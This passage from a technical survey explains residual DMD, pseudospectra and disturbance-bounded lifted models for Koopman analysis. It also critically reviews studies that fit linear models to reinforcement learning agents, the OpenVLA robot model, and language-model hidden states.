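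This can happen even though the one-step prediction for any fixed observable becomes accurate as the dictionary grows. At every dictionary size, the prediction is completely wrong for some other observable, here ψₙ, and the matrix's eigenvectors may involve exactly that observable. Colbrook and Townsend (2021) mention a partial guarantee for bounded operators in *Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems*. Some of the fitted eigenvalues approach the spectrum if their eigenfunctions don't become uncorrelated with every fixed observable as the dictionary grows. The eigenfunction ψₙ fails this condition because it oscillates faster and faster. No algorithm can determine in general whether the condition holds.

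### Checking an eigenvalue with residual DMD

Colbrook and Townsend's method, residual DMD (ResDMD), tests each eigenvalue and eigenfunction against the real system. Testing them against the fitted matrix would be pointless, since they satisfy its eigenvalue equation by construction. The relative residual, whose square ResKoopNet uses as its training loss, is

res(λ, φ) = (root-mean-square size of φ(F(x)) − λφ(x)) / (root-mean-square size of φ(x))

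The snapshots already contain everything needed to estimate it. With M snapshot pairs, and * for the conjugate transpose, define three matrices of average products:

G = Ψ_X Ψ_X* / M, H = Ψ_Y Ψ_X* / M, L = Ψ_Y Ψ_Y* / M

EDMD uses only the first two, since its matrix is A = HG⁻¹. ResDMD adds L, which contains the products of next-step values with each other. The method then has four steps:

1. Compute A and its eigenvalues λ, with their row vectors w.
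2. Compute L from the same snapshots.
3. For each pair, calculate

   res(λ, φ)² = w(L − λ̄H − λH* + |λ|²G)w* / (wGw*)

   where λ̄ is the complex conjugate of λ.
4. Discard every pair whose residual exceeds a chosen tolerance ε.

The formula in step 3 comes from multiplying out the square of wΨ_Y − λwΨ_X, the list of errors on the recorded data. The formula does not project these errors onto the dictionary, so as the data increase, it converges to the residual for the full, infinite-dimensional operator, even though every matrix in it is finite.

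In the cat map example, the pair to test is λ = 0 with φ = ψₙ. The error φ(F(x)) − λφ(x) is ψₙ₊₁, which is as large as ψₙ, so the residual is 1 and the pair fails the test at any sensible tolerance.

How close a surviving eigenvalue is to the spectrum depends on the operator. Colbrook and Townsend proved that, in the limit of unlimited data, every surviving eigenvalue lies in the ε-pseudospectrum. This is the set of numbers that can be in the spectrum after the operator changes by at most ε. If the operator is normal, meaning it commutes with its adjoint, all these numbers are within ε of the original spectrum. Frictionless, reversible systems have normal operators.

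A system that settles down usually has a non-normal Koopman operator, whose pseudospectrum can be much larger than that of a normal operator with the same eigenvalues. The two-by-two matrix from the previous section, with 0.9 on the diagonal and 1 in the upper right corner, has 0.9 as its only eigenvalue. Changing the lower left entry from 0 to 0.01 moves the eigenvalues to 0.8 and 1. If the entries are only known to within 0.01, we therefore can't tell whether the system decays.

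Filtering also cannot restore what the matrix missed. For the cat map it leaves nothing at all. Colbrook and Townsend's second algorithm therefore ignores the matrix's eigenvalues. It places a grid of points z over the complex plane and, at each point, finds the combination of observables with the smallest residual. The points where this minimum is below ε form an estimate of the pseudospectrum. For the cat map and any λ on the unit circle, the combination

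ψ₁ + λ⁻¹ψ₂ + … + λ⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ψₙ

has a residual of √(2/n), which is 0.1 for 200 observables. The second algorithm thus finds the circle using the same dictionary for which every EDMD eigenvalue was 0. It costs more, because it solves a separate minimization at each grid point.

The computed residuals, like invariance proximity, are all zero when there are as many independent observables as snapshots. In *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke (2022) recommend building the dictionary from one set of snapshots and computing the residuals on another, which must be large compared with the number of observables.

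They also recompute the modes after filtering by fitting the state to the remaining eigenfunctions alone, and this fit may be poor. If the filter removed the eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5 from our exact example, the other two would give correct predictions of x₁ but poor ones of x₂. Anyone using a filtered model has to check how much of the state the remaining eigenfunctions can reproduce, as well as their residuals.

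### How long an approximate eigenfunction stays accurate

A residual describes one step, but it also limits the error over many. Scale φ so that its root-mean-square size is 1, and let r = Kφ − λφ be the one-step error, of size ε. The errors add up as they did for the lifted model, so after n steps the difference between Kⁿφ and λⁿφ is

λⁿ⁻¹ r + λⁿ⁻² Kr + … + Kⁿ⁻¹ r

If neither the norm of K nor the size of λ exceeds 1, each of the n terms has size at most ε, so the total error is at most nε. With a residual of 0.001, the error after 50 steps is at most 0.05, or five percent of the eigenfunction's original size.

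An error of five percent may still be too large if the eigenfunction's value is close to zero. With λ = 0.9, the terms in the sum shrink, so the error can never exceed 0.01. But 0.9ⁿ falls below 0.01 after 44 steps, and from then on we can't tell from the forecast how much of the eigenfunction's value remains.

The norm of K is at most 1 for systems that preserve area or volume, and more generally when the data follow a distribution that the dynamics leave unchanged. This condition can fail for an agent that steers toward a target. An example is x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) with states spread evenly between −1 and 1. After one step, all the states lie in the middle nine tenths of the interval, so an observable concentrated there grows in root-mean-square size. The norm of K is 1/√0.9, or about 1.054. If we know only that |λ| is at most 1, the error bound after 50 steps rises from 50ε to about 239ε.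 With a residual ε of 0.001, the bound is 0.24 instead of 0.05.

### The Duffing oscillator test

An undamped Duffing oscillator is a good test because its spectrum, like the frictionless pendulum's, is known to be the unit circle. Any fitted eigenvalue well inside the circle is spurious and would suggest that a frictionless system loses energy.

In their introductory guide, Colbrook and colleagues fitted EDMD to 20,000 snapshot pairs with a time step of 0.3, starting from random states in a square. Their dictionary contained 50 radial functions centered on clusters in the data. Most of the eigenvalues were spurious, and larger dictionaries did not fix this. The pseudospectra computed from the same snapshots and dictionary correctly formed rings around the unit circle.

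*Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024) reports a more demanding comparison, which tested the oscillator with and without damping, increased the size of the dictionary, and repeated the experiment with ten random data sets. EDMD did not converge with or without damping, but the paper's own method converged in both cases with the same data and dictionary. Like the second ResDMD algorithm, this method computes the smallest residual at each point of a grid, but it then searches near each point for a local minimum and reports those minima as the spectrum. It also bounds the distance from each reported value to the true spectrum.

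That bound needs information beyond the snapshots. The theorem assumes that the system preserves a measure such as area, and that we know a limit on how sharply F can change. The damped oscillator does not preserve area, so we need another way to limit how far its operator is from normal. A later section covers the case without such assumptions.

Besides the oscillator, the same researchers compared the two methods on a periodic flow past a cylinder, two chaotic systems, an electrocardiogram and sea surface heights. EDMD again produced spurious eigenvalues on all of these except the periodic flow.

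### Changing the operator or the function space

Whether an eigenvalue is spurious can depend on which observables we allow. *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (Herwig, Colbrook and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving the transfer operator. This operator is the adjoint of the Koopman operator, and it moves probability densities, rather than observables, forward in time. The example is a map of the circle for which the transfer operator's eigenvalues on a space of very smooth functions were already known. Apart from 1 and 0, they are the powers of a complex number with absolute value 0.75 and of its conjugate.

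EDMD with 41 sines and cosines (in complex form) reproduced these eigenvalues so closely that a plot showed no difference. Yet on the usual space of square-integrable observables, the Koopman operator of this map has only the eigenvalue 1, and the ordinary residuals did not support the others. The others are still eigenvalues of the operator on a larger space, which includes generalized eigenfunctions too irregular to have a root-mean-square size. When Herwig and colleagues computed the residuals with an inner product suited to that space, the residuals confirmed the eigenvalues.

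For a second circle map, EDMD produced large eigenvalues that were not in the spectrum even in the larger space. Residuals were large near these eigenvalues and small near the correct leading ones. A residual can therefore separate true from false eigenvalues, but only after someone has chosen a function space, and an engineer may not know which space suits an unfamiliar system.

Herwig and colleagues also developed a kernel-based residual for the transfer operator itself. With enough data, it cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the true residual, so a large value is grounds for rejecting an eigenvalue. The reverse bound does not hold, so a small value does not confirm one. They applied the residual to 2,500 recorded configurations of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, each described by 30 coordinates. Two eigenvalues close to 1 had eigenfunctions that separated the molecule's known long-lived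 shapes. The paper describes the computed eigenvalues as reliable, but because the bound is one-sided, the eigenfunctions' agreement with the known shapes is better evidence for this than the small residuals.

Reproducing kernel spaces, the function spaces used earlier for pointwise error bounds, allow a stronger check. Boullé, Colbrook and Conradie (2025), in *Convergent Methods for Koopman Operators on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, start from the fact, mentioned earlier, that the adjoint operator K* moves kernel functions along with the states. Write k_x for the kernel function at x, and let g be a combination of those at the recorded states:

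g = c₁ k_x₁ + … + c_M k_x_M

Then K*g is the same combination of the kernel functions at the successor states, all of which are in the data. The inner product of two kernel functions is a value of the kernel, so we can calculate ‖K*g − λg‖ exactly. If the snapshots are free of noise, the residual is correct for any finite number of them.

This also gives forecasts for individual states. The value of an observable h after n steps from x is the inner product of h with (K*)ⁿk_x. If we can write k_x as a combination of approximate eigenfunctions of K*, bounding their errors bounds the forecast error at x, rather than an average error over states. The nε argument still requires a bound on the operator's norm in the kernel's space.

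Kernel EDMD does not get these advantages automatically. Its eigenvalues also suffer from pollution and missed spectrum, and need the same kind of check. The results of Boullé and colleagues are simplest for the adjoint of the Koopman operator. Their method needs only one limit to compute the adjoint's pseudospectrum, but two successive limits to compute that of the Koopman operator itself.

### Labels, rare states and temporary growth

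A small residual is evidence that some observable grows, decays or oscillates at about the stated rate. The eigenvalue cannot establish what the mode represents, which is usually what people want to know. An oscillation at the frequency expected from an agent correcting a car's steering could equally come from the car's suspension, and a closed-loop model does not separate the two. Changing the policy and checking whether the mode changes would be a better test of whether the mode represents the agent's corrections.

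The sea ice study by Colbrook and colleagues illustrates the difference between verifying a mode and interpreting it. They applied EDMD to monthly satellite images of the Arctic from 1979 to 2021 and found 17 eigenvalues with small residuals among many spurious ones. The eigenvalue at 1 corresponds to average ice cover. Others have angles that match a yearly cycle and its harmonics. The rest belong to eigenfunctions that decay slowly, over a typical time of 233 months. Several of these are approximately products of one decaying eigenfunction with seasonal ones, as the product rule predicts.

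The decaying modes suggest a connection with the loss of ice under climate change, but Colbrook and colleagues call it "likely nuanced" because the observed loss has not been steady. At lead times longer than one month, the filtered models classified ice and open water more accurately than both a leading physical model and IceNet, a neural network with 44 million weights, but that accuracy doesn't explain why a mode decays.

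Rare states are a separate problem because the ordinary residual is an average, which can be small even when the error in a small region is large. In the quadratic system from the previous section, the fitted coefficient of 0.975 is also the model's eigenvalue, and its relative residual is only 0.019. A filter with a tolerance of 0.05 would accept this eigenvalue, although the model's forecast from x = 1 is almost entirely wrong after 100 steps.

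Even exact eigenvalues do not guarantee that a trajectory is safe. If the two-by-two matrix from earlier, whose only eigenvalue is 0.9, is the exact rule for a system with state (x₁, x₂), every trajectory eventually decays to zero. But when the system starts at (0, 1), x₁ is n × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ after n steps, which rises to 3.87 before it starts to fall. It passes 2 at the third step, so the system would hit a wall at x₁ = 2.

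Eigenfunctions can support a safety proof if we have an error bound that holds at every state. Suppose λ = 0.9, and |φ(F(x)) − λφ(x)| is at most 0.01 wherever |φ(x)| ≤ c. From any such state, the next value of |φ| is at most 0.9c + 0.01, which is no larger than c if c ≥ 0.1. A trajectory that starts in the set where |φ(x)| ≤ c therefore never leaves it, and is safe for all time if the set contains no bad states.

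## What do linear models reveal about trained agents?

Most of the systems in the previous sections have known equations, so researchers could check a fitted model against them. Nobody has usable equations for a large neural network acting in its environment, and only a few studies have fitted linear models to trained agents.

Some of these studies model the agent's behavior by tracking the environment, for example the angle of a pole that the agent is balancing. Others model the agent's internal activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to choosing an action. Safety requirements usually concern the environment, such as keeping the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. We can state this requirement directly in a behavior model, but in a model of activations only if we also know how to calculate the angle from the activations. Two networks can also choose the same action in every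 state while computing it differently, so a difference in activations need not mean a difference in behavior.

### Linear models of three simple agents

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (Redman, 2026) models the behavior of agents on three standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Acrobot, it applies torque to the middle joint of a hanging two-link arm to swing the free end above a line. In LunarLander, it fires engines to land a spacecraft on a target.

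Redman trained the agents with two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, using 25 independently initialized agents in each case. At regular intervals during training, each agent played 100 new episodes of up to 200 steps in CartPole, 500 in Acrobot and 1,000 in LunarLander. DMD with control then gave a model of the form

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t)

The observables z were time-delayed copies of the environment's state, with four delays for CartPole and five for the other tasks. The input u had one entry for each possible action, equal to 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the rest.

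Redman calculated two numbers from each model. One is the size of the largest eigenvalue of A, as a measure of stability. The other is the rank of the controllability matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

where n is the number of observables. The columns of this matrix are the directions in which actions can push the observables, either immediately or over later steps, and the rank counts how many of these directions are independent. Redman divides it by the highest possible rank. A value of 1 means that, in the linear model, some sequence of inputs can take the observables anywhere.

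| Task | Better-performing agents | Largest eigenvalue of the better agents | Redman's interpretation | Controllability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | PPO | Closer to 1 | More stable | Similar for both, rising with training |
| Acrobot | A2C at first, PPO by the end | Fell further | Less stable | Rose further for PPO |
| LunarLander | PPO | Smaller | More stable | Higher for PPO |

The eigenvalue fell on all three tasks, but Redman interprets the fall as a gain in stability on CartPole and LunarLander and as a loss of stability on Acrobot. Redman attributes the difference to the task, because the Acrobot agent needs a brief, powerful swing rather than a settled position. Both interpretations can make sense, since a drop from 1.1 to 1 removes growth, while a drop from 1 to 0.9 makes the motion die out faster. In linear systems theory, however, faster decay normally counts as more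 stability. To use the eigenvalue as a sign of progress, we need to know in advance which kind of motion the task requires.

The A2C agents' reward on CartPole barely changed during the first 1,000 epochs of training, but late in that period the largest eigenvalue fell and the controllability rank rose. Redman took these changes as a sign that the agents were improving and trained them for another 1,000 epochs. Their reward then began to rise and was much higher by epoch 1,600.

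This is stronger evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards, because the hypothesis came before the additional training. Still, it comes from one algorithm on one task, with a measurement every 200 epochs. On LunarLander, the A2C agents' measures improved early and then stalled, and these agents performed worse than the PPO agents. The study also compares the two measures only with reward. Simpler statistics, such as how random the agent's choices are, might have given the same early warning.

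### Does the model describe the agent or the environment?

In the model above, the agent chooses u, while A and B describe how the environment responds. The physics of the cart and pole does not change as the agent learns, so a fit that recovered it exactly would give the same A and B for every agent at every stage of training. With CartPole's standard settings, linearizing the equations around the upright position gives a largest eigenvalue of about 1.08 per step, which is above 1 because a pole left alone falls over.

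The fitted eigenvalues nevertheless varied between agents. Redman suggests that different behaviors bring out different aspects of the same environment, which is reasonable for a nonlinear system. Another possibility is that the policy has leaked into the matrices, because feedback can make it impossible to separate A from B. For example, combining x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) with the policy u(t) = −0.3 x(t) gives x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t). Any A and B with A − 0.3B = 0.9 fit the resulting data perfectly:

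| A | B | Size of the eigenvalue | Controllability rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (true) | 1 (true) | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.826 | −0.248 | 0.826 | 1 |

The last row is the least-squares solution with the smallest coefficients, computed with the pseudoinverse. It makes an unstable environment look stable and gets the direction of the action's effect wrong. The rows differ on both of Redman's measures, and more data from the same policy would not show which row is correct.

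This failure occurs whenever the actions are exact linear combinations of the observables. A richer dictionary can make it more likely, because a deterministic policy is a function of the state, and a dictionary that can represent more such functions also comes closer to representing the policy.

The problem is somewhat less severe for the agents in Redman's study, because their actions are discrete. Suppose a deterministic CartPole policy pushes right whenever a weighted sum of the state coordinates is positive, and left otherwise. If that sum follows a normal distribution centered on zero, linear functions of the state explain only about 64 percent of the variation in the action. Least squares can estimate B from the other 36 percent. But this remainder still depends on the state, so it may be correlated with the nonlinear physics that the dictionary doesn't capture. The estimate of B would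 then include some of the dictionary's error.

Policies that sample actions from learned probabilities provide some independent variation in their actions, but this variation usually shrinks as a policy becomes more confident. Some of the change in A and B during training could therefore come from the data becoming less useful for separating their effects.

A better experiment would add random actions to the ones the agent chooses and record how the environment responds. If we only want to know how the agent and environment behave together, we can instead leave out the actions and fit a closed-loop model. In the example, this gives an unambiguous eigenvalue of 0.9 but doesn't measure controllability.

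Redman's action encoding also affects the controllability rank. CartPole has one input for each push direction, and exactly one of the two equals 1 at every step, so the agent controls only the difference between the two columns of B. If both pushes had the same nonzero effect, the agent would control nothing, but the rank would still be at least 1.

### What a good fit can hide

Before fitting, Redman reduces the data to its main directions of variation, with a setting of 0.95 for CartPole and 0.99 for the other tasks. With such a setting, PyDMD, the software used for the study, keeps just enough directions to account for 95 or 99 percent of the data's total squared size. The number of directions can differ between agents, which makes their normalized ranks harder to compare.

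This truncation could also affect the eigenvalues. A well-trained CartPole agent barely lets the pole tilt, so the tilt contributes little to the total. Truncation might then remove the tilt and its unstable eigenvalue, and the agent would appear to have made the system more stable. The choice of units also matters because expressing the angle in degrees rather than radians multiplies its squared size by about 3,300.

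Redman also assumes that the spectrum consists entirely of separate eigenvalues, reasoning that a successful agent should not behave chaotically. But a system that isn't chaotic can still have a continuous spectrum. A frictionless pendulum does, because its period depends on how far it swings. The fit cannot confirm the assumption, since a fitted matrix has finitely many eigenvalues whatever the true spectrum is. Residuals would at least test the individual eigenvalues.

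The study checks the fit only by requiring a mean squared reconstruction error below 0.01. An error of 0.099 in every coordinate would pass. CartPole ends an episode when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, or 0.21 radians, so a model that passes could be wrong by almost half the permitted tilt. The check also cannot detect the feedback problem, since the model in every row of the table above reconstructs the data perfectly.

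The two measures may still be useful for monitoring training, where they only need to change consistently. Predicting what would happen if the agent acted differently requires a correct B, and the study does not show that its models have one.

### A robot's activations as observables

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of a much larger agent. OpenVLA is a seven-billion-parameter model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. It learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. Molinari and colleagues present a theorem and an experiment on whether it also acquired a world model, by which they mean internal knowledge of how the scene will change.

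The theorem is about the embedding e(t), a vector that summarizes the camera image at step t. It assumes that each embedding alone determines the next, e(t+1) = F(e(t)), and it uses the activations of OpenVLA's layer 15 as the observables for EDMD. As the number of data points and then the number of observables go to infinity, the EDMD model's prediction of any fixed observable K steps ahead converges to the true value in the root-mean-square sense. Most of the proof comes from a 2018 convergence theorem by Milan Korda and Igor Mezić.

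The assumptions fit a robot arm poorly. The theorem requires ergodic sampling from an invariant distribution, but real episodes start from a reset and end when the task is over. The closed-loop equation requires each embedding to determine the next one, but a single image does not show how fast the arm is moving. The number of observables must grow without limit, but the layer has only 4,096 activations. Molinari and colleagues acknowledge that using a finite number of observables leaves some error, and they call their choice of observables "a pragmatic heuristic".

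Even if all its assumptions held, the theorem would not be evidence of a world model, because it does not depend on what OpenVLA has learned. The same guarantee would hold for any complete family of observables, such as polynomials or sines and cosines on a bounded region.

Molinari and colleagues recorded 400 episodes (66,931 steps) from the four task groups of LIBERO, a robotics benchmark. They then trained probes, which are small models that take a network's activations as input, to predict the change in the embedding, e(t+K) − e(t), for four values of K. The table gives the share of the variance in new data that the best probe explained (R²).

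| Task group | 1 step ahead | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

In all 16 cases, probes with access to activations beat probes trained only on the current embedding. Linear probes did at least as well as small neural networks, though 400 episodes may have been too few to train the networks. For an early version of OpenVLA, probes on activations did not consistently beat probes on embeddings.

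R² rises with K partly because the target contains −e(t), so a probe with access to e(t) can predict some of the change without any information about the future. If e(t+30) were unrelated to e(t) but had the same variance, such a probe would still explain half of the target's variance. The comparison with the embedding probes therefore matters more than the values in the table.

That comparison shows that the activations contain additional information, for which there are several possible explanations. In 12 of the 16 cases, the best probe used the activations in addition to the embedding, so it had more information than the baseline. The embedding is an average over image patches, which discards much of the detail about where things are. OpenVLA's layers process the patches before the activations are averaged, so the activations may preserve a better description of the present scene. They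 might also encode which way the arm is about to move, which would help predict the next image even if the network did not represent the consequences of its actions. A baseline that included the chosen action would help test this last explanation.

The probes therefore support the claim that OpenVLA's activations help to predict how the scene will change, but not that OpenVLA uses this information when it chooses an action. To test that, researchers would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the action changes as expected. Molinari and colleagues say their averaged activations do not allow this test. The study also does not produce a lifted model that an engineer could verify, because the probes predict embeddings and no matrix advances the activations from one step to the next.

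### Comparing networks by their dynamics

Linear models can also be used to compare networks with each other. Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced in 2023, fits a DMD model with time delays to each network's hidden activations. It then looks for the change of coordinates that brings the two matrices as close together as possible:

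DSA(A₁, A₂) = the smallest value of ‖C A₁ Cᵀ − A₂‖ over all rotations and reflections C

This removes arbitrary differences between two networks, such as the order of their units. The result depends on the number of delays. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) notes that this number can be difficult to tune.

DSA can mistake a difference in inputs for a difference in the networks themselves. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits a model with an input term and compares the two networks' controllability matrices. In these models, z describes the network's hidden activations and u describes what the agent observes, whereas in Redman's models z describes the environment and u describes the agent's action.

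Huang and colleagues also replaced ordinary DMD with control, which gives misleading results when researchers can record only some of a network's units. An input may reach an unrecorded unit first and affect the recorded ones several steps later, which distorts the estimate of B. Their alternative, Subspace DMDc, uses past measurements to account for the missing units. They tested it on artificial networks that combined one of two internal matrices with one of two input matrices. Each network had 20 units, of which the method could observe two. A score of 1 means that the method grouped the networks perfectly:

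| Method | Grouping by internal dynamics | Grouping by response to inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DMD with control | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace DMDc | 0.94 | 0.83 |

These scores come from one example, but Subspace DMDc was consistently better across 100 random repetitions.

Huang and colleagues then trained 15 agents with recurrent networks to find the source of an odor in a simulated turbulent wind. They compared the five best agents, which succeeded in 20 to 65 percent of episodes, with five that never succeeded. The successful agents responded to inputs similarly to one another and differently from the failed agents. Observations also influenced more dimensions of the hidden activations in the successful agents than in the failed ones. The internal dynamics of the two groups did not differ significantly.

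These results are tentative because each group had only five agents. Agents that fail also visit different places and smell different things from agents that succeed, so their fitted matrices could differ even if the networks responded to the same input in the same way. Running both groups on the same recorded observations would separate differences in the networks from differences in their input.

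Feedback is less of a problem here than in the one-line example because turbulence makes the odor partly random. But Huang and colleagues warn that separating internal dynamics from inputs may be intractable when the input is a linear function of the state. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies the method to agents whose input includes their own previous action. That action depends partly on earlier hidden activations, so the same difficulty could arise.

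The comparison can also follow how a network's weights change during training, rather than its behavior or activations. In *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues asked when two training processes are conjugate, meaning that a continuous and invertible map turns the trajectories of one into those of the other. They used a theorem that two systems settling at stable fixed points are conjugate exactly when they have the same Koopman eigenvalues. Like Redman's later study of agents, the paper assumes that useful training is not chaotic.

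The method recovered a known equivalence between two optimization algorithms. Redman and colleagues then trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, with 25 networks of each size. The eigenvalues for networks with 5 hidden units differed noticeably from those for networks with 40, while the eigenvalues for networks with 10 were much closer to those for 40. The difference between 5 and 40 was significant under a standard test, but not under a second test that shuffled the eigenvalues between the groups. The method also found different training dynamics in transformers that undergo grokking, a delayed improvement on new data, and transformers that do not.

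Two conjugate systems can have different fitted eigenvalues. For example, the map h(x) = sign(x) x² conjugates the system x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) to x(t+1) = 0.25 x(t), but DMD applied to x gives an eigenvalue of 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Their spectra match only if we also allow observables such as sign(x) x² for the first system and sign(x) √|x| for the second. A difference between fitted spectra may therefore come from the choice of observables (the dictionary), and the networks studied are far too complicated for anyone to find the missing observables by hand.

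### Hidden states of language models

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Several researchers therefore treat each token as a time step and the last layer's activations, or hidden state, as the state of the system.

*KoopSTD* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to compare language models. The method separates the hidden states into fast and slow components, fits a DMD model and removes eigenvalues with large residuals. Zhang and colleagues first checked that it could group systems with known dynamics, including a chaotic weather model and recurrent networks trained on a memory task. They then found that larger language models had more consistent dynamics across inputs than smaller ones. This trend does not explain why larger models perform better.

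Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReLaX*, use eigenvalues to change how a language model learns. When reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, its responses often become less varied, and it may stop discovering better strategies. ReLaX tries to prevent this by encouraging more varied internal dynamics:

1. Train a dictionary of 50 observables on hidden states from the first training step, using the spectral residual loss from ResKoopNet, and then keep it fixed.
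2. Fit a matrix to the hidden states of each response.
3. Calculate the variance of the sizes of the matrix's eigenvalues, which the method calls dynamic spectral dispersion.
4. Encourage higher dispersion in responses that earn above-average rewards.
5. If a response's dispersion exceeds 10, add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The method improved average scores across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with the same reinforcement learning algorithm (GRPO) without these additions:

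| Base model | GRPO | ReLaX |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 26.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 34.8 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 37.6 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 27.1 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 44.1 | 52.3 |

Making the dispersion bonus ten times stronger reduced performance, and training collapsed when the bonus also applied to responses with low rewards. Zhang and colleagues also note that an individual response's dispersion does not correlate strongly with whether it is correct.

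These results are good evidence that the training method works, but weaker evidence that the eigenvalues describe how the model reasons. A variance above 10 requires at least one eigenvalue with a size above 3.1, so under the fitted matrix some combination of observables more than triples at every token. But each observable is the output of a sigmoid function, which lies between 0 and 1, so no combination of them can keep growing at that rate. When Zhang and colleagues removed the threshold of 10, the dispersion grew until training became unstable. At least in that experiment, the large eigenvalues could have described the hidden states for at most a short stretch of text.

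The hidden state at the last layer is also not a complete state in Koopman's sense, because the next hidden state depends on all the earlier text. Two passages could have the same hidden state at one token and different ones later. Adding the model's stored information about the earlier text to the state would fix this but make the state much larger. The dictionary comes from the model at the start of training, and a small residual at that point does not guarantee a small one after the model has changed.

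*Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) treats a transformer's layers, rather than its tokens, as time steps. The method runs the network once before training, fits DMD models to the changes between layers, and uses the eigenvalues to estimate the probability that training will become unstable. The eigenvalues only have to predict an outcome, which is a weaker requirement than explaining the network's reasoning, and researchers can check the prediction by training the network.

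Researchers can encourage linearity during training instead of fitting a linear model to a finished agent. In *KIPPO*, Cozma, Harris and Qi (2025) train an encoder and a linear model alongside a PPO agent, which chooses its actions from the encoder's output. On simulated control tasks, this raised average rewards by 6 to 60 percent over ordinary PPO. The training only encourages approximate linearity along trajectories the agent follows, and Cozma and colleagues judge the method by its rewards rather than by the accuracy of the linear model.

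## When does a proof about the linear model hold for the real system?

A proof about a fitted matrix applies to the real system only if the model also accounts for how far its predictions can differ from the system's behavior, and so is an abstraction of that system.

The usual repair is the disturbance term from Aspeel and Ozay's lifted model:

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t) + w(t), with w(t) in W

The set W must contain the residual Ψ(f(x, u)) − AΨ(x) − Bu for every state x and action u in a stated domain. The guarantee holds only while the real system stays in that domain.

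### A worked example

Take the system x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.1 x(t)², with x between −1 and 1, and the observables z₁ = x and z₂ = x². The next value of x is exactly 0.5 z₁ + 0.1 z₂, so its residual is zero. The next value of x² is

(0.5x + 0.1x²)² = 0.25x² + 0.1x³ + 0.01x⁴

The linear model keeps 0.25 z₂ and misses 0.1x³ + 0.01x⁴. This residual rises steadily from −0.09 at x = −1 to 0.11 at x = 1, so the repaired model is

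z₁(t+1) = 0.5 z₁(t) + 0.1 z₂(t)
z₂(t+1) = 0.25 z₂(t) + w(t), with −0.09 ≤ w(t) ≤ 0.11

Suppose x must be at most 0.33 after two steps. Without w, the model gives x(2) = 0.25 x(0) + 0.075 x(0)², which never exceeds 0.325, so the model meets the requirement. The real system violates it when it starts at x = 1, moving to 0.6 and then to 0.336. The repaired model adds 0.1w to the prediction, which raises the maximum to 0.336, so the false proof fails.

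The requirement concerns only x, whose residual is zero. The problem came from the error in x², which affects x one step later. W therefore has to cover every observable in the model, including those that do not appear in the requirement.

The limits on w are valid only while x stays between −1 and 1. Here x does stay there, because the system maps that interval into the interval from −0.4 to 0.6. We can therefore add up the errors over any number of steps. The error in z₂ never exceeds 0.11/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.147, and the error in x never exceeds 0.1 × 0.147/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.03.

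The largest actual error is 0.011. The bound is looser because it lets w take its worst value at every step, whereas the real residual shrinks with x. Recomputing W on a smaller domain reduces the difference. After the first step, x lies between −0.4 and 0.6, where the residual is between about −0.006 and 0.023. With these limits, the long-run error bound for x falls from 0.03 to about 0.006.

### What happens outside the domain

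Now add a constant push of 1 to the same system:

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.1 x(t)² + 1

The next value of x² becomes 1 + x + 0.45x² plus the same residual as before, so on the interval from −1 to 1 we get the same W. The repaired model is stable, and from any starting state in the interval, its x never exceeds 3.8. But the real system has no resting point. Starting from x = 1, it passes 4 at the seventh step and keeps growing forever.

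The bound on w was correct inside the domain, but the system left the domain at the first step, when x reached 1.6. At x = 4 the residual is about 9, roughly 80 times the assumed maximum. The step-by-step domain check described earlier would have detected the exit immediately.

For systems without inputs, Wang, Jungers and Ong (2020), in *Computation of invariant sets via immersion for discrete-time nonlinear systems*, do this for all time at once. They call a lifted model an approximate immersion if its residual stays in a bounded set W throughout a stated region. Given a permitted set X, they look for starting states from which the system never leaves X. A state x passes their test if, for every k,

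C Aᵏ Ψ(x) lies in X ⊖ (CW ⊕ CAW ⊕ … ⊕ CAᵏ⁻¹W)

The matrix C recovers the state from the observables, ⊕ adds sets, and ⊖ shrinks X by a margin. The linear model's prediction, before any error is added, must therefore stay inside X with enough room for all the error that could have built up by step k. Every starting state from −1 to 1 satisfies this condition in the first example, but no starting state does in the example with the push.

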